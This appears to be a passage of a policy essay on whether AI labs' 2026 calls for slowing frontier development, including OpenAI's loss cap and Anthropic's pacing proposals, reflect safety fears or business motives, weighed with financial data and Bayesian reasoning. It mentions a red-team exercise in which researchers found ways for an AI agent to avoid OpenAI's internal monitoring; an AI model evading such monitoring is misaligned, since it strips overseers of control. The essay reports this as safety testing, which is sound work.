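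Larsen and his co-authors work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that urgently wants a slowdown. They concluded that the cap would be good but worse than other pacing plans. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap. They also worry that labs would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Somebody might steal those methods, or a lab might jump forward as soon as the cap was lifted. They would therefore also restrict research into pretraining methods, and have a reasonable third party judge compliance, which Pachocki's post does not provide for.

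### What each design would do for a lab's business

The cap would probably save too little money for training costs to explain the companies' calls for a slowdown. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, often far less. On chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rent for $2 to $3 an hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million to $210 million. Banning one run of that size would save about 2% of Anthropic's nearly $10 billion compute bill for the third quarter.

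A cap could save a lab money, since the next models may take much larger training runs and some of the experiments leading up to them would become pointless. But the lab could spend the savings on reinforcement learning, and its rivals would push it to do so. A lab that mainly wanted to spend less would do better to propose a limit on total research compute, which neither Pachocki's cap nor Amodei's waiting period would impose.

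The cap fits the market catch-up explanation better, because it would stop competitors from making a lab's existing models obsolete by pretraining a much stronger one. But a competitor could still pull ahead through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with o3.

Like the ceiling in the 2023 pause letter, the cap would bind the leader most. Which lab would reach it first depends partly on how each lab splits text into tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 30, the one that splits it into 30 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, and the one that splits it into 40 has a loss of 0.75. A crude cap on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic sooner than an equally good OpenAI model.

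A skeptic might suspect OpenAI of choosing a measure that would stop its main competitor first. OpenAI employees quickly answered that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the difference was easy to correct. Kaplan warned that each lab measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. OpenAI also revealed its progress to competitors by publishing its curve.

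Amodei's second essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make a lab wait before using a new model in research on its successors, and it would save little money.

A wait before using new models in research would slow a lab more if it trains them often. If a lab trains one every three months, its researchers would be working with the previous model about 15% of the time under the 14-day wait that Anthropic is testing, and between two-thirds and nearly all of the time under the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law.

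Such a rule would most hurt the lab that gets the most research out of its own AI. Based on METR's evidence, Anthropic may well be that lab, or close to it. A competitor that relied more on human researchers would lose much less. The rule therefore fits a purely commercial motive less well than the perplexity cap does, at least with the longer waits, since Anthropic would give up little with a 14-day wait.

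Kaplan's alternative has a similar effect. He would measure loss, the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A lab trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose the last measure if it expected to score highest on it.

Amodei also keeps to Anthropic's summer position on state laws and liability, which gives companies little legal protection. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that he would let the US government temporarily halt frontier development for safety reasons. That is hard to reconcile with his rejection of a pause, unless he means an emergency power that officials would rarely use. Either way, he would give the government control over the timing of Anthropic's products.

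### The claim that progress has stalled

Another possible motive is that larger training runs may no longer produce much better models. If so, a pause would let a lab stop them before investors noticed, and take credit for being responsible.

In 2025, OpenAI's loss curve would have supported part of this claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.

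By the time the labs asked for a slowdown, however, pretraining was improving again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of OpenAI's figures, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimated that loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A company trying to hide a stall would have had more reason to ask for a pause in 2025, when loss was still falling slowly.

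OpenAI would give up nothing under a cap that no company could reach for years, but by these figures, a cap near 0.70 could take effect in 2027.

OpenAI measured its curve on a small amount of code and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape came from the way OpenAI measured it, but Mowshowitz doubted this. OpenAI also produced the numbers itself, and a lab accused of stalling has an interest in showing that it isn't.

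Other evidence supports this. 机器之心 reports that the loss of Anthropic's models has fallen too, and that an unreleased model from November had a much lower loss and a markedly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Outsiders can't test the unreleased model, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, covers released ones. The index had been rising by about 14 points a year. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched about two months earlier. At the usual rate, a five-point rise would have taken over four months.

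METR also had access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate is hard to reconcile with a stall, even though it applies less to vaguer work, such as deciding which problem to study, and readers cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

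Pachocki thinks another burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, which counts against the weaker claim that the labs expect a stall later. It would be strange to publish that if he wanted to prepare investors for disappointment. He does admit that nobody knows how low loss can go, and it cannot fall forever because some text is impossible to predict.

### What OpenAI did

By early September, OpenAI was already warning about automated research while doing more and more of it. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), dated 6 September, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in a piece also titled *An Alien Mind*, summarised Pachocki's position as saying that OpenAI would hold back further scaling by itself if necessary, but could not solve the problem alone. According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running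 research*, OpenAI also reported on 6 September that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday.

Altman told staff that month that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so it could keep serving existing ones. A pause in training could have freed chips for those customers. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) had already listed a compute shortage among the cynical explanations.

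This would be a commercial motive, but not the market catch-up motive, because a company that is turning customers away doesn't need to wait for demand to grow.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that their essay named no outside verifier. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), from the newsletter Moveable Feed, relays reports that OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model after its own researchers raised safety concerns. If the reports are right, OpenAI gave up revenue from a model it had already paid to train, and a wish to save money would not explain that decision.

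Neither step lasted long enough to stop new products. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and the curve it published included an unreleased model with an even lower loss. OpenAI also kept signing long contracts for computing power.

OpenAI gave outsiders some access, though less than Amodei had proposed. In October METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which describes a three-week test of the company's safeguards by researchers from METR and Redwood Research. They found ways for an AI agent to avoid monitoring, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. The test was useful but temporary, whereas an embedded evaluator stays at the company.

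### What Anthropic did

Anthropic has begun to keep its September promise. Amodei writes that embedded evaluators are now at work there. METR's assessment shows that outsiders can reach conclusions the company may not like. It found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The finding was published in the month of Anthropic's stock-market listing, which was awkward for the company. But Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. It said the redacted material might help other developers go faster, which is a sensible safety reason but also one a company would give to protect trade secrets.

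Anthropic's most costly voluntary limit is delaying the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), Amodei wrote that no security incident had caused the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if the safeguards are still not good enough. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees to safety work.

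Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". Six weeks is almost a quarter of the six months in which Anthropic's models earn most of their revenue, and competitors did not have to wait. The delay saved Anthropic little money, since it only postponed the cost of the training run, and the company's contracts for computing power had kept growing. The delay is therefore better evidence of concern about safety than a request for everyone to slow down would be.

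But the delay probably hurts Anthropic's business less than it appears to, because the company can release the November model, or something built on it, while it waits to pretrain the next one. Customers might not notice a gap until later in 2027.

The order of events also suited the listing. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the day before it began presenting its shares to investors, and Amodei disclosed the delay on 30 November, eleven days after trading began. A company worried about its share price might well choose that order, but there is no direct evidence that Anthropic did so for that reason. Investors seem not to have minded, since the shares reached a record four days after the announcement.

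Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances have occasionally forced its decision.

### How to read the continued releases

The simplest reading is that the labs were insincere. Within ten weeks of the September endorsements, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models. If the executives believed that AI was becoming too capable to control, they could have withheld those models, as Anthropic had done with Mythos in the spring.

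The other reading is that each lab wanted to slow down only if its competitors did too. A lab that slows down alone loses customers, so it would keep releasing models until its competitors accepted the same limit, whether it wanted to prevent a catastrophe or protect its profits. The labs also had not promised to stop releasing models. Pacing means slower improvement, and a lab can release a model in November that it mostly trained before September.

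This second reading fits OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well, because both also took steps that would make a joint limit easier to reach. They published loss curves that labs normally keep secret, and Anthropic plans to share more data with OpenAI and others. A lab that wanted only a reputation for caution would not have needed to do this.

Google's motives are less clear. It had endorsed a slower pace in September, yet the independent tester Artificial Analysis titled its November review *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, and it ranked third, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A lab waiting for a joint slowdown has a reason to keep up with its competitors, and to hurry if it expects a limit soon. But Google was also behind, and would have wanted to release better models quickly even without talk of a slowdown.

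## How the motives can be tested, and how the cases compare

Google's quick releases in November are about as consistent with wanting a joint slowdown as with wanting to catch up, and much of the evidence about the other labs is just as ambiguous. An observation is evidence for one motive only if that motive made it more likely than the others did. If a lab that feared a catastrophe and a lab that was short of money would both have acted the same way, the action doesn't help us tell them apart.

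Accusers often show that a fact fits a business motive without asking whether it fits the safety explanation just as well. Defenders make the same mistake when they treat a lab's request for inspections as proof of sincerity, since competitors who wanted to restrict output for profit would need inspections too.

### Why profit and timing are weak evidence

A lab's profiting from its own proposal is weak evidence of a business motive. A lab that expected to lose money from a slowdown can't have proposed it for the money, so a profitable proposal keeps the business motive possible. But in the two-lab example used earlier for OpenAI, a joint slowdown quadrupled both labs' profits regardless of what their executives believed. Suppose every proposal made for business reasons would be profitable, and four out of five sincere ones would be too. Learning that a proposal is profitable then multiplies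 the odds of a business motive by only 1.25.

The argument also applies to people who oppose a slowdown. Three days after Amodei's September essay, the head of Nvidia advised AI developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that labs train on and would lose sales if the labs slowed down. That is a reason to check what its chief executive says, but not to dismiss it.

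Suspicious timing is weak evidence of a business motive because so much happened in 2026. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) counted three American companies, all owners of frontier labs, that might go public that year at valuations above $1 trillion each. No company had ever gone public at such a high valuation on a US exchange.

Much of the year fell close to a step in Anthropic's stock market listing. The company filed its draft S-1 on 1 June, published the S-1 on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. A date picked at random between the start of May and the end of November had a 59% chance of falling within 30 days of one of those events. If the list also includes OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July and the announcement of the Sanders-Casar bill on 3 September, every day from 2 May to the end of November falls within 30 days of an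 event. Whenever a lab spoke in that period, a skeptic could point to a nearby listing or hostile bill, or a defender could point to a nearby incident.

A commenter whom 张 quotes found it suspicious that Anthropic waited until September to propose a concrete plan. But 12 September was 44 days before the S-1 became public, so the 30-day test would not link that date to Anthropic's listing.

Timing is stronger evidence for a motive when we could have used that motive to predict the date in advance. The safety explanation predicts that a lab will change course soon after a serious failure, and OpenAI paused part of its training four weeks after disclosing the break-in. The market catch-up explanation predicts that calls for a slowdown will follow a period of disappointing sales. We could test this well if the labs published monthly sales figures.

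### What each motive predicts

A lab's actions would vary more across the four explanations than its statements would. For each explanation, the table lists the behaviour we would expect from a lab with only that motive.

| | Safety | Cost | Market catch-up | Regulatory timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending plans | May still grow, with more for safety work | Shrink, or grow more slowly | Move from research to sales and serving customers | Unchanged |
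| Use of freed compute | Safety research and monitoring first | Return it, sublet it or sign fewer new contracts | Serve customers | Little to use, because training barely slows |
| Form of cap preferred | Covers every route to dangerous capability, including unreleased models | Limits total research compute | Keeps all labs' current models on sale longer | Sets a standard the lab already meets |
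| Costly checks | Accepts them, even alone | Accepts checks that catch rivals cheating | Accepts checks that catch rivals cheating | Wants to design the checks itself |
| Rules lobbied for | Bind the lab itself and leave it open to lawsuits | Limit spending by every lab | Also restrain open-weight and foreign rivals | Override stricter laws or burden smaller rivals |
| A slowdown that hurts the proposer | Accepts it if it lowers the danger enough | Refuses unless it saves money | Refuses if customers would leave | Praises it in public and lobbies against it |

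Current spending is a poor test of a lab's motive, because any lab that wants everyone to slow down will keep spending until the others agree. New long-term contracts, such as OpenAI's November deal with TensorWave, are a better test of the cost explanation.

How a lab uses freed compute distinguishes a cost motive from a market catch-up motive fairly well, but it distinguishes a safety motive from catch-up less well than the table suggests. Customers were waiting for capacity in 2026, so even a lab that slowed down over safety fears would want to sell them some. The amount of freed compute that went to safety research is more useful for telling those two motives apart.

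Whether a check helps identify the motive depends on what it examines. Competitors who wanted to limit spending would need someone to count training runs and chips, but not to read internal safety discussions and publish what the company left out of its risk report. The evaluators at Anthropic can do some of both, and only the safety work favours the safety explanation.

The form of cap a lab proposes also helps test its motives, because it shows what the lab wants to limit. No leading lab has asked for a ceiling on total research compute, which would be the simplest way to cut everyone's costs. A lab that wanted to save money might avoid asking for one because its motive would be too obvious, but it would then give up most of the savings it wanted.

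### A worked example

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, can be used to combine observations. It multiplies the starting odds between two explanations by how much more likely each new observation is under one than under the other. All the numbers below are invented.

If a lab's motive is at first judged equally likely to be mainly business or mainly safety, the odds are 1 to 1. The lab then calls for a slowdown close to its stock-market listing. If a lab with a business motive would do that with probability 0.6 and a lab with a safety motive with probability 0.4, the odds become 1.5 to 1 (0.6 divided by 0.4) in favour of a business motive.

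Next, the lab accepts intrusive outside evaluators. Suppose the probability of that is 0.2 for a lab with a business motive and 0.6 for a lab with a safety motive. The observation is three times as likely under the safety motive, so the odds of a mainly business motive fall from 1.5 to 1 to 0.5 to 1, a probability of one in three.

| | If business | If safety | Odds, business to safety | Chance of business |
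|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Call close to a listing | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Accepts intrusive evaluators | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

The evidence halves the odds of a business motive, but people who start from different odds will still disagree at the end. A skeptic who starts at 3 to 1 in favor of a business motive ends at 1.5 to 1, a 60% chance. Someone who trusts the lab and starts at 1 to 3 ends at 1 to 6, or about 14%. Their argument is more productive if they say which number they dispute.

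The 0.4 is the easiest figure to dispute. If "close to a listing" means within 30 days of an event in Anthropic's listing, a lab that ignored the listing would still have had a 59% chance of looking suspicious in those seven months of 2026. Because 0.59 is so close to 0.6, the timing would then provide almost no evidence.

### When the observations are not independent

Multiplying works only if, once the motive is known, one observation doesn't change the probability of the other. That is often false here. A company about to sell shares has lawyers and bankers who want it to look responsible, and it may accept evaluators for that reason. Suppose a lab that has a business motive and is close to a listing would accept them with probability 0.5, not 0.2. The second step then multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.6, giving 1.25 to 1. The chance of a business motive becomes 56% instead of 33%, which reverses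 the conclusion without any new evidence about the lab.

Counting one fact several times causes a similar error. A draft filing, meetings with investors and the first day of trading all follow from a single decision to go public, so together they should count about once. A skeptic who treated them as three suspicious coincidences and multiplied by 1.5 for each would raise even odds to almost 3.4 to 1, a 77% chance of a business motive.

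Defenders can also double count evidence. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, its published loss curve and its criticism of its own reports may all come from one policy of openness. If the company adopted that policy because cautious business customers like it, all three are much weaker evidence that fear motivates it.

A careful analyst would group observations that share a cause and estimate how likely each group, taken as a whole, is under each motive. The analyst would also allow for mixed motives, since a company may fit neither "mainly business" nor "mainly safety" if its founders fear AI and a slowdown would also help its finances.

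### The data to gather, and who holds it

Quarterly accounts are the easiest data to get, at least for Anthropic, which has to publish them now that it is listed. So far they fit the cost explanation badly. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was −13% in the first quarter of 2026 and 19% in the second. If the company asked for slowdowns when money was tight, it should have done so in the first quarter. But in February it dropped its pledge to pause, and in June, during its best quarter to that point, it asked for the option to slow down. The margin did fall to 11% in the third quarter, when Amodei published his first pacing essay, but three quarters are too few to establish a pattern.

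OpenAI's accounts are known mostly through leaks, and that will probably remain true until the company goes public. Google's and xAI's spending on models is hard to isolate because it is part of much larger companies' accounts.

The labs hold the best figures on how they divide their compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's total bill for the first half of the year, about 55% of its revenue, but a bill of that size could come from heavy training or from heavy use by customers. A monthly split between training, experiments, safety research and inference would test three of the four explanations at once. Embedded evaluators could confirm the split without publishing the details.

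Suppliers and business partners have some of the evidence needed to test these motives. Augment noted that SpaceX's filing revealed Anthropic's contract with xAI months before Anthropic's own accounts became public. According to Nolan, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies can therefore see much of how fast Anthropic's customers are catching up.

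Quarterly federal lobbying reports show how much a company spent and on which subjects, but not which side it took. The changes a lab's lobbyists propose to a bill's text would be more revealing. Legislators and their staff have the drafts of those changes, and at the state level, public-records laws may make some of them available.

### Documents from the lawsuits

Internal documents could provide information that none of these figures can. Two lawsuits may lead to the disclosure of some, because each side in a civil case can demand relevant papers and messages from the other before trial, a process called discovery.

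On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of frontier models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on a California law against unfair business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws much of its case from the executives' warnings. It accepts the warnings as true ("Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong") and quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly, and Musk's comparison of AI development to summoning a demon.

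If the companies tell the court that their warnings were speculation, they support the skeptics, but standing by the warnings helps the plaintiffs. Their choice would be poor evidence of motive, because defence lawyers will use whatever argument wins. Fighting the case would also be weak evidence. An order against five American companies would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so a lab with any of the four motives would have reason to oppose it.

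Documents obtained in the lawsuit would be better evidence of motive than the pleadings. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) describes the case as being about bioweapons and cyberattacks, so the plaintiffs will probably ask for safety tests, incident reports and internal estimates of danger. If executives' private estimates were much lower than their public ones, that would be strong evidence against the safety explanation. Matching estimates would support it but wouldn't rule out a business motive as well.

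The antitrust suit that subscribers filed in September should produce different documents. To prove an agreement to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", in the wording Huamani quotes, the plaintiffs need the labs' messages to each other from around 12 September. They would also want any forecast of how a slower pace would affect prices and profits. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), so they may be less interested in lobbying documents.

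Lawyers in both cases will publish the documents that help their side. The nonprofits gain from evidence that executives were truly afraid, and the subscribers gain from evidence that those executives expected to profit, so reading the documents from only one case would be misleading. Either judge could also dismiss the case before discovery, and a company can withhold legal advice and ask the court to seal trade secrets.

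The most useful document would be a financial forecast comparing a slowdown with continued racing. Every large company makes forecasts, so its existence would prove little. The important details would be who asked for it, whether it reached the people who wrote the essays, and whether they changed the proposal after reading it.

### How an event study works

Share prices are another kind of evidence, because investors bet money on who will gain from an announcement. An event study tries to measure how much of a price change the announcement caused. Mitchell and Mulherin used tobacco share prices this way in their work on the advertising ban.

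The researcher first chooses a short window around the event, often a day or two. Data from the preceding months show how the share usually moves with the market. The simplest model is

expected return = a + b × market return,

where b is the share's sensitivity to the market and a is its usual drift. Subtracting the expected return from the actual one gives the abnormal return. The researcher then compares that with the share's ordinary unexplained movements, to see whether it is large enough to be more than chance.

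Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so the first US trading day after it was Monday, 14 September. Nvidia fell 3.4% that day and the S&P 500 fell 0.5%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. Suppose Nvidia usually moves twice as much as the market and has no drift. Its expected return was then −1.0%, which leaves an abnormal return of −2.4%. If its unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 2%, an abnormal fall at least that large would happen by chance on about one trading day in nine.

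### How markets reacted in September

The wider pattern is harder to attribute to chance. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that an index of semiconductor shares was down almost 6% that morning, while Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%. Amazon was down 1.6%. In Asia, the memory-chip maker SK Hynix closed more than 6% lower and SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, lost 10% (凤凰网, *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌*, 2026).

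Gil Luria, the analyst who doubted that the labs would slow down, offered Roytburg an explanation for the split. If AI improved more slowly, the big cloud companies could stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". Their revenue would continue while their spending fell, and chip makers would lose the orders.

But a fall in chip shares is consistent with several motives. Investors sold because they expected labs and cloud companies to buy fewer chips, and they would have expected that whether the labs slowed down out of fear or to save money. A slowdown meant to let customers catch up would hurt chip makers less, since labs would still need chips for inference, but it could easily have produced some fall. The fall shows that investors thought a slowdown had become more likely, but not why Amodei wanted one, which investors didn't know either.

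The 2023 pause letter is a useful comparison because it came from a nonprofit with no models to sell. AI shares also fell sharply but briefly after it, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu.

Meta's rise is ambiguous even as evidence of who would gain from a slowdown, because two different arguments predict it. In Luria's argument, Meta gains by spending less on data centres, on which it spends heavily. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought that Meta and other developers could catch up by pressing ahead while OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down.

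The window also contained too much other news. That Monday, oil rose above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and investors were expecting the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Comparing chip makers with cloud companies removes some of the effect of oil and interest rates, because they affect both groups, though perhaps not equally. But it can't remove the effect of other AI news. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the week before, with a warning that spread widely, and Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's listing came out on the same Saturday as the essay. The postponement alone might explain much of SoftBank's fall.

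Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares to study. 张 reported that on Hyperliquid, an online trading platform, assets linked to OpenAI fell 7% that weekend and those linked to Anthropic fell 2.8%. Both companies had called for slower progress, but only OpenAI had postponed its listing, so part of the difference probably comes from the postponement. The cost explanation implies that OpenAI had the most to gain from a joint slowdown, but traders evidently didn't see the weekend's news as good for the company.

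Anthropic's fall was also small compared with the later effect of its disappointing third-quarter revenue, which Mowshowitz estimates lowered its value on prediction markets by about 4%. These markets are thin and of different kinds, but they suggest that traders thought a call to slow the whole industry mattered less than one disappointing quarter.

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, was the first that researchers could have tested on Anthropic's own shares. By then the shares had traded for only six full or partial days, far too few to estimate how they normally move. Even the first day's 17% gain is hard to interpret because US indexes were hitting seven-month lows, as Stan reported, so the gain relative to the market was probably larger. A slowdown call in the second half of 2027 would be much easier to study.

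Event studies could be more useful for testing the regulatory-timing explanation. If a proposed rule would burden smaller competitors, their shares should fall and the leaders' shares should rise when the rule becomes more likely. A rule that improved safety but raised costs for all developers would lower both groups' shares. Researchers could check whether the two groups' shares move in opposite directions on days when Congress or the White House advances one of the labs' plans, if enough smaller developers are publicly traded by then.

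### The seven cases side by side

Between March 2023 and September 2026 the likely winners changed from the labs behind the leader to the leader itself.

| Case | Who proposed it | Who would gain | What they gave up | Best fit | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Labs behind OpenAI | Nothing, as it had no models | Safety | Musk signed while secretly starting a rival lab |
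| Anthropic's essay, June 2026 | Favaro and Clark | Anthropic, through its reputation | Almost nothing, as the offer depended on rivals | Safety | The company's business plan relied on the process it wanted to be able to slow |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Lab staff and two nonprofits | Staff with shares, if profits rose | Little by signing; Coxon later lost his unvested shares | Safety | Executives signed, and OpenAI helped with the wording |
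| Regulatory plans, summer 2026 | Amodei, Hassabis and Altman | Closed labs, over open-weight developers | Some freedom over releases | Regulatory timing | Exemptions for small developers; Anthropic defended state laws |
| OpenAI's turn, August–September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI, if rivals also slowed | Training time and a 2026 listing | Safety | Weak results also explain the postponed listing |
| First pacing essay, September 2026 | Amodei | The leader, and labs with unused capability to sell | Privacy from outside evaluators | Safety and market catch-up, about equally | Anthropic set no limit on its own pace, and its sales were already growing fast |
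| Caps and speed limits, November–December 2026 | Pachocki and Amodei | Labs whose models a stronger one would replace | Secret loss curves; six weeks of pretraining at Anthropic | Safety | Both labs had just released stronger models |

A business motive is the best explanation only for the regulatory plans, and it fits some of them better than others. OpenAI's early federal plan, which has a detailed section on overriding state law, fits this motive well, while Anthropic's plan fits it poorly. Hassabis's plan falls in between, because the industry would help write the first tests but would eventually lose control of them.

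Cost isn't the best fit anywhere, even at OpenAI, which needed the money most but chose a form of pacing that saved little.

Concern about safety fits most of the cases partly because it is compatible with almost anything a lab does. A lab that says it will slow down "only if our rivals do the same" could sincerely fear the technology and still either delay a model or release four in seven weeks. A case that fits the safety motive is therefore usually weak evidence for it. Stronger evidence comes from cases that could have counted against it, such as Anthropic's delay in pretraining while its competitors carried on.

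The seven cases are also not independent tests, because Anthropic or its staff took part in five of them and many of the same people appear repeatedly. Several cases look sincere only to the extent that Amodei is sincere, so if he isn't, all of those cases will be misleading.

Comparing companies can help test whether a shortage of money drove the calls. If it did, the labs that needed money most should have spoken first and most often. Anthropic, whose operations were bringing in cash, began asking in June. OpenAI, which had much larger losses, followed in August. Musk endorsed the September essay three months after SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion (according to CBS News) in its own listing. Google joined in although it could pay for training from its profits. Meta could also pay, but its chief executive complained about talk of doom. The order of the calls doesn't match the companies'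 need for money. It matches their leaders' earlier statements about danger somewhat better, with Anthropic at one end and Meta at the other.

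## What a business motive does to the credibility of a slowdown proposal

If internal documents proved that a lab had called for a slowdown mainly to save money, people might doubt the lab's testimony that AI is dangerous, the design of the slowdown it proposed, or the case for slowing down at all. The motive affects the case for slowing down least, though skeptics often treat it as if it refuted that case.

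A business motive does the most damage to a company's testimony about its unreleased models, because outsiders can't inspect them. It is also a reason to read the proposal's design more closely, since a self-interested author may have left out whatever would hurt the company. But the text is public, so anyone can work out whom the proposal binds and whom it exempts without knowing the author's motive. The case for slowing down also depends on facts that the motive doesn't change, such as what happened at Hugging Face and how much researchers could achieve with more time.

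### When the source of a claim matters

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because experiments support it, even though the dream was no evidence for it. People can likewise judge a greedy executive's slowdown proposal by what it would do.

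The source of a claim does matter when people have to take it on trust. A lawyer may ask an expert witness who is paying for the testimony, because the jury can't repeat the expert's work. The same question wouldn't refute a mathematical proof, because readers can check the steps. When Kaplan argues that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning, readers can follow the reasoning and look at the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5. If an executive says that an unreleased model alarmed the staff, readers have only the executive's word for it.

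### How much a warning is worth

The effect of a motive on testimony can be calculated with Bayes' rule. Suppose there is a 20% chance of serious danger before anyone speaks. A lab that knows the truth always warns if the danger is real, and warns with probability *b* if it isn't. A business motive raises *b*, because it gives the lab a reason to warn either way. After a warning,

chance of danger = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8*b*).

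The table shows what this means in 100 imaginary cases, 20 of them dangerous. All the numbers are invented.

| *b* | Warnings when the danger is real | Warnings when it isn't | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 64 | 24% |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 20% |

If a business motive would lead a lab to warn about AI whether or not the danger was real, its warning isn't evidence either way, and listeners should keep the beliefs they already had. The motive doesn't make the danger less likely, so it is a mistake to conclude that AI must be safe because the labs only want to sell shares.

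Most people don't know a lab's motive. If they think *b* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1, its average is 0.55 and a warning raises the chance of danger to 31%. They should therefore take the warning somewhat seriously, even though it may be worthless.

The result depends on the assumption that a lab always warns of a real danger. A lab might keep quiet about one for fear of lawsuits or regulation. If it warned with probability 0.5 when the danger was real and 0.8 when it wasn't, a warning would lower the estimated probability of danger to 14%. Sacks's argument that frightened companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence is similar, since it implies that a lab with real fears would stop building instead of publishing essays. But a lab with real fears may keep building because its rivals do.

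A lab's warning can become more credible when someone with no financial stake gives the same one. If that person's *b* is 0.1, the chance of danger rises from 20% to 71%, even if the lab's own warning counted for nothing. Coxon's resignation, which cost him his unvested shares, therefore adds more than another essay by a chief executive would. The second person needs separate evidence, though, because a professor who only repeats a lab's figures adds very little.

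### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that a speaker can credibly give more detail through cheap talk when the speaker's interests are closer to the listener's.

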